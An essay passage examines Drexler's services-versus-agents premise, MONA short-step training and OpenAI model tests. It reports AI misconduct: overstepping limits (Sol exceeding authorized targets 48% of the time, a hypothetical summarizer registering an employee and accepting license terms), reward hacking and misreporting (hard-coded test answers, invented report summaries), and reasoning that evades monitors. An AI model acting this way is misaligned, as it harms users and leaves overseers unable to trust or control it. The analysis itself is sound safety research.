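Other developers have stopped training components separately, partly to improve performance. According to Hu and colleagues, SimpleTIR trains reasoning and tool use in one continuous loop, which reduces the mismatch that separate stages often introduce. Search-R1 trains reasoning and search together and produced more effective searches than imitation alone. Neither result shows how much performance is lost by training them separately, and imitation is a weaker alternative than good step-by-step rewards would be. Cursor departs further from MONA by applying the final reward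 even to the summaries that its model writes for its own later use.

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* proves that learning from outcomes is statistically no harder than learning from step scores, under standard assumptions about how well the training data cover the possible attempts. This weakens one reason developers might adopt step scores anyway, which is that they could make learning much easier. However, very long tasks may not satisfy the proof's assumptions.

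Scoring every step also takes more work. At two minutes per step, a person would need 96 hours to score a full round of the size used in *RLAnything*. Auditing one step in 30, as Byrnes's version allows, would cut that to just over three hours. An AI overseer could score many more steps, as in the MONA experiments, but it might be easier to fool.

### What short-step training leaves open

MONA can teach a model only strategies whose value the overseer can foresee. In 2016 AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol partly through a move that experts first took for a blunder. An overseer forecasting from human knowledge would have given that move a low score. Rejecting such moves in Go would only weaken play, because the rules define winning exactly. Where success is harder to define, a step that nobody understands might be brilliant or might exploit a fault in the scoring, and Farquhar and colleagues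 are willing to give up the brilliant steps to avoid the exploits.

Byrnes expects the loss to be very large, possibly so large that a highly capable AI trained this way could do nothing significant. Byrnes assumes future systems that learn roughly as a human brain does over a lifetime, and warns that the estimate might not apply to language models. The loss is probably smaller for language models, because they already learn a good deal of human planning in pretraining. An overseer may also do well enough without being right every time. A reply in the discussion of the MONA post gives the example of an agent booking a restaurant table. If a careless overseer approves a click on the menu, they can still approve going back at the next step, so the agent is slow but still useful.

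Long-run aims can also come from the overseer's scores. Suppose a company trains a model to maintain its servers, and the overseer scores each step by how much it will help keep them running all year. Requests for spare machines would score well because spare machines nearly always help. Even though no reward would pass between steps, the model could learn to favor acquiring machines and might carry that preference into another job. The overseer would have knowingly approved each request, so this preference would be easier to notice than one that arose in training without the overseer's approval.

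A company could bring long-run incentives back without changing the step scores. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studied systems such as content recommenders, which can raise their scores by changing which users they serve or what those users like. When the researchers added meta-learning, an outer process that adjusts how a system learns, some systems began to raise their scores this way. Something similar might happen if a company trained many versions of a model on single steps and kept whichever version earned the most over six months.

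A single step can also contain a lot of planning. In Byrnes's version, an AI could think privately for five hours before proposing one email, and this would still count as one step. Training would reward whatever made the proposal look good, including setting subgoals, inventing strategies and predicting how the auditors would react. Byrnes thinks the AI could later use these skills to carry out a plan that extends well beyond the email, if it had acquired long-term goals from elsewhere.

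MONA also doesn't prevent hacks that fit inside one step. The coding model sometimes wrote a program that just listed the expected answer for each test. The researchers' penalty for long programs removed the incentive to do this, but MONA itself did not. The researchers advise developers to make steps no larger than an overseer can evaluate accurately, and small enough that no single step could do unacceptable damage. For a very capable model, steps that small might be too short for useful work.

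Developers would probably apply short-step training to a model that already has habits from long tasks, and there is encouraging but limited evidence that it would remove them. Farquhar and colleagues started MONA training from an agent that always blocked the camera, and it learned the intended behavior about as quickly as an agent starting from scratch. This worked because blocking the camera earned less approval than pushing a box straight into the hole. If a coding model habitually leaves notes for its later sessions, and the overseer gives the same score with or without them, the average advantage of leaving a note is zero, so short-step training would not change the habit. It also might not stop a model that already had a long-term aim from choosing a step that commits its later copies to that aim.

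Short steps can also add up to a long plan, as they are meant to in MONA. An overseer who approves each useful step could guide a model through a months-long project, and the resulting system might be as persistent as any agent trained on whole tasks. It would fit the services model better than such an agent, because people could examine the approvals and the code that joined the steps. But they would also have to examine the steps together, since a series of acceptable steps can still do harm.

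Competition may prevent companies from using MONA, because it scores lower than ordinary training on the measured reward almost by definition, and companies that sell coding agents compete on measured success. Farquhar and colleagues, who published MONA in 2025, did not recommend it for the systems of that time because developers could still detect and correct most hacks. OpenAI took that approach with its long-running model, adding new tests and a monitor instead of shortening its training horizon.

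This approach works only for hacks that somebody notices, and MONA is mainly useful against unnoticed ones. A company that waited for clear evidence before switching might wait too long. An evaluation kept out of training could reveal the difference earlier, as the hidden tests did in the coding experiment. But a company with such a good evaluation would be tempted to use it as a training reward, and would then lose its independent check.

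## Who decides that a service becomes an agent

When a laboratory trains a model on whole tasks, it affects every firm that later builds on that model. Such a firm may want only a narrow service and know nothing about the training, yet end up with an agent. Spelled out, this argument against Drexler's premise has four steps:

1. The most capable components come from training on long tasks.
2. That training leaves dispositions in the model, which persist when another firm uses it for something else.
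3. Buyers cannot easily get equal ability without those dispositions.
4. An application can therefore contain an agent that its builder did not set out to make.

Developers advertise that they train their leading models to complete long tasks. It is less certain that the resulting dispositions carry over to other tasks. Working habits seem to carry over, since a model trained on office tasks went on to test its code more often. There is less evidence that aims do, and the effect that researchers found in o3 did not appear in Olmo 3. But the argument doesn't depend on a lasting aim, because a habit of getting around obstacles could be enough to surprise a firm that expected a tool.

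For short, repetitive work, buyers can often get equal ability without these dispositions by using a small model. For harder work, they may have little choice. When OpenAI (2025) introduced o3 and o4-mini, it said it was merging their reasoning abilities with those of its conversational models, and that future models would add "proactive tool use". OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4*, from March 2026, presents the company's first general-purpose model with built-in computer use. A firm that wants OpenAI's best writing now has to take a model that is also trained for computer use. The firm cannot count on keeping an older model either, since OpenAI has already begun to retire o3 and o4-mini.

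The conclusion also depends on the application giving the model a way to act, which the four steps leave out. Builders often have innocent reasons to provide one, such as letting a model read a web page.

### Agents on purpose

The best reply to this argument is that the change from service to agent is deliberate. OpenAI said in 2025 that it had used reinforcement learning to teach o3 and o4-mini when to use tools as well as how. It called the models a step toward a ChatGPT that can "independently execute tasks on your behalf". In September 2026, Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* described a model designed to work directly inside software instead of recommending what a person should do next. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists uses that include filling out online forms, updating customer records, researching online and drafting summaries.

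*Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, treats the same fact as a warning. It argues that laboratories are trying to make AI systems agentic because users want it, and that engineers couldn't keep increasingly effective systems docile just by wishing to. Today's products are good evidence for the first claim. They are poor evidence for the second, because if every leading developer trains for agency on purpose, we can't tell from their models whether it would have appeared anyway.

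So Drexler can say that, as he expected, people built these agents because they wanted agents. But then the laboratory that picks the training tasks and rewards makes much of the decision to make an agent, and the firm that assembles the application mainly decides how much the model can access.

It also matters what "on purpose" means, because people could deliberately do any of three things:

- put an agent in this particular application
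- make models that act as agents in general
- give a model the particular aims that it ends up acting on

### A summary behind a registration form

Suppose a property company buys a service that summarizes market reports. The vendor built it on a general model and gave the model a browser so that customers could paste in a link instead of uploading a file. One link leads to a page with two introductory paragraphs and a button for the full report. The model clicks the button and reaches a registration form. It enters the company's name and an employee's email address, ticks a box to accept the publisher's terms, and downloads the report. The summary is excellent, but the employee starts getting sales calls, and the company has agreed to license terms that nobody there has read.

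By Drexler's working definition, the system looks like an agent, since it planned how to reach a result and acted on the world to get it. Neither the company nor the vendor meant to put an agent in this application. The vendor connected the model to a browser only so that it could read pages. A model without training on long tasks would probably have used the same browser to summarize the two introductory paragraphs.

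The laboratory did mean to make agents. If the model was Astra, it had combined two of its advertised uses, filling out forms and drafting summaries.

It is harder to say whether anyone intended the particular aim. The laboratory wanted its model to finish what users ask for, and presumably did not want it to accept contracts on behalf of people who had never seen them. According to Axios, OpenAI research vice president Amelia Glaese said that the company took care to teach Astra "to stay in bounds of what the user intended". But the employee who pasted in the link had probably never thought about registration forms, and so had not yet formed an intention about them. The model had to guess what the employee would want, because some users would be delighted to get the full report and others would be furious.

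A laboratory can also build an agent on purpose and get behavior it did not want. After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorized target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time when run without the released product's safeguards, while its successor, Astra, never did. OpenAI had trained both models to be agents, and it describes the difference between them as an improvement in alignment.

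On a separate set of computer tasks that OpenAI selected to provoke misbehavior, Sol scored 22.0%, Claude Opus 5 scored 11.5% and Astra scored 2.4%, where lower is better. OpenAI also ran Sol with an automatic reviewer that can deny its actions, which lowered its score to 4.3%, still higher than Astra's score without the reviewer. These are OpenAI's own tests, and Astra differs from Sol in much besides its alignment training. Still, the results suggest that a vendor's choice of model can matter as much as the safeguards around it, and that the laboratory can change how the vendor's service behaves without consulting the vendor.

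Now suppose the vendor removes the browser. An ordinary program fetches the page and passes its text to the model, which writes one summary and stops. The text includes the button's label, but the model can't click the button, so no registration takes place. The application no longer contains an agent, although the model's weights and the laboratory's intentions are unchanged. The original agent needed both the laboratory's training and the vendor's browser.

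The tendency to finish the job might still show in the text. Instead of explaining that it had seen only an introduction, the model could write a confident summary of a report it had never read. OpenAI tested its models for misleading claims about their own capabilities, and reports a rate of 12.2% for Sol and 4.2% for Astra. Inventing a report's contents is a somewhat different fault, but in both cases the model claims to have done something it couldn't do. The company would at least know this kind of problem, and could catch it by comparing the summary with the page.

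This second run supports Drexler's case because it shows that the vendor can still keep an agent out of the application. But the vendor has to know that it is making this choice. Adding a browser looked like a small convenience, and it created an agent only because of training that the vendor had no part in.

### Why tools turn into agents

Some writers expected this long before laboratories could train such models. In 2011 and 2012, Karnofsky proposed that advanced AI could work like Google Maps, which calculates the best route and displays it for the user to accept or ignore. In his view, any program that can calculate the best action can display it instead of carrying it out. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents would be more intelligent than such tools and would outcompete them in the market.

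The market argument is partly about speed. If a person accounts for half the delay in a stock-trading system, even an infinitely fast program can only double the system's speed. The gain from removing the person grows as the program improves. Suppose a model browses for four minutes to produce a summary, and a person spends another four minutes approving its clicks. Removing the person makes the job twice as fast. If a later model browses ten times as fast, the job takes 4.4 minutes with the person and 0.4 without, so removing the person makes it eleven times as fast.

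People can also become a source of errors. Gwern writes that in chess contests between teams of people and programs, the people increasingly lost games through their own mistakes from about 2007. Gwern accepts that laws and the fear of disasters may slow the change, but thinks the pressure will always be there. That pressure is probably modest for many office jobs at present. In OpenAI's simulations, Astra takes roughly 40 minutes per task on a test of computer use, so a few approvals would add little time, though most customers would rather not have to be available to give them.

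Gwern's less obvious claim is that agents also think better, because finding things out involves choosing what to look at, how long to spend on it and what to ask for next. AlphaGo reached professional strength by learning to predict human moves, but became superhuman by playing games and exploring positions that no person had recorded. Scott Alexander's *Book Review* of Drexler's report similarly noted that people decide which books to read and whose advice to seek, and wondered whether AI could keep solving hard problems without doing the same. AI systems had solved them without making such choices up to 2019, but by 2025 OpenAI was training o3 to choose its own web searches.

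This makes Karnofsky's separation hard to maintain. The summarizing model followed the link to find out what the summary should say, so it had no finished calculation to display before it acted. A vendor can still forbid all action, but the answers to some tasks will then be worse.

Gwern adds a short proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always decline to act and do what the tool would have done. The proof assumes that the agent has learned when acting is unhelpful. It also covers only performance, so a model that registers for every report it finds may write better summaries than any tool and still be worse for the company.

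A separate post, *Tools want to become agents*, makes a weaker argument. If someone asks a tool for the best plan to reach a goal, the plan should make good use of every available resource, and one of the most useful is the AI itself. A model without a browser might sensibly respond to a question about how to get the full market report by recommending that the vendor give it a browser. A person would then decide openly whether to do so, which is all that Drexler's premise requires.

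The record since then supports the market argument well and the argument about intelligence in part. OpenAI increased the computing power for reinforcement learning tenfold while developing o3 and still saw clear gains. But most of the knowledge in these models comes from predicting text, which is about the most tool-like form of training. The laboratories combined the two methods deliberately, but their choice was not entirely free, because a laboratory that sold only tools would probably lose customers to its competitors.

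### What critics said in 2019

Drexler's early readers anticipated much of this. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who wrote a widely read summary of the report in January 2019, thought that it did not engage with the usual worry about reinforcement learning. Shah pointed out that a trained system with an external memory could do its own planning while in use, separately from the training procedure. In the discussion below the summary, Shah described one scenario as concrete and somewhat plausible. In it, someone runs powerful reinforcement learning in a very complex environment and gets a long-term planner, because nothing else would do well there. Shah couldn't tell what Drexler thought of it.

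Another participant, Wei Dai, asked why nobody would simply connect a service that makes plans to one that carries them out and give both access to the internet. Drexler's premise allows for this, since someone would be assembling an agent, but it would be less reassuring if the assembly were quick. Shah replied that any dangerous subgoals would then be "one level up", in the plan instead of in either service, and so should be easier to find and fix. Wei Dai's example of such a subgoal was deceiving anyone who might interfere with a plan to cure cancer.

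Shah's reply depended on one service passing a human-readable plan to another. A model trained on whole tasks makes and revises its plan within one continuous attempt, so there may be no handover to inspect. People can inspect its written reasoning instead, but they can't rely on it. OpenAI found Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than Sol's in tests that asked the models to evade monitoring, although Astra still seemed to struggle to hide the reasoning that complex tasks need.

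*Comments on CAIS* (Richard Ngo, 2019) probably came closest to the present argument. Ngo noted that many researchers hoped to reach general intelligence by training agents in simulated worlds, and argued that such agents would not be bounded in the way Drexler predicted, even if people used them as services. He was half right, since laboratories did train agents by reinforcement learning and sell them as services. But they started with models trained to predict text and used tasks that end, which leaves more of Drexler's bounds in place than Ngo expected.

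Ngo summed up the objection as a dilemma. Powerful services are hard to make individually safe, while weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. The summarizing service has a mild version of this problem, since a weak model gets no further than the introduction, while a powerful one accepts a contract to get the whole report.

Ngo also expected companies to remove people from the loop once people could no longer improve on an AI system's advice, and then perhaps to give the combined system a goal such as maximizing shareholder value. Drexler agreed that this was dangerous and considered it more relevant than the other threats under discussion. It doesn't contradict his premise, because the company would be deliberately choosing everything, including the goal. The registration form is a harder case for him because the company chose little of what happened.

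### One safe design

In *The Resource Frame*, Drexler replies to such critics that "showing that some architectures avoid the problem is sufficient". The summarizing service without a browser is such an architecture, and any vendor can build it today around a leading model.

But the premise that agents appear only where someone assembles them covers every application, so a single agent that nobody assembled would refute it, and examples of safe designs can't establish it. No such agent is well documented. The registration case is invented, and in the known incidents, including the one at Hugging Face, people had deliberately deployed agents that then went too far. The invented case would refute the premise only if connecting a browser doesn't count as assembly. If it does count, the premise survives, but it offers little protection to a vendor who doesn't know that connecting a browser is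 enough to create an agent.

Current commercial products have some features of the design that *The Resource Frame* recommends, in which people choose among plans and AI systems act within set limits. In ChatGPT, GPT-5.4 can show its plan at the start, and the user can redirect it while it works. Astra is off by default for large organizations, so an administrator decides whether to enable it, but that decision covers the whole model and not its separate tendencies. OpenAI also monitors Astra's reasoning and actions and can automatically stop those that look unauthorized.

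The main difference from Drexler's design is who decides when to ask a person. Drexler organizes the work so that people choose between plans. OpenAI explains that in Codex, Astra can ask a question and continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer. If no answer comes, it makes sensible assumptions where appropriate but waits before consequential decisions. This is convenient and probably what most customers want, but it means that the model judges which decisions are consequential. If the summarizing service worked the same way, the property company would hear about the publisher's terms only if the model judged that accepting them was important enough to mention.
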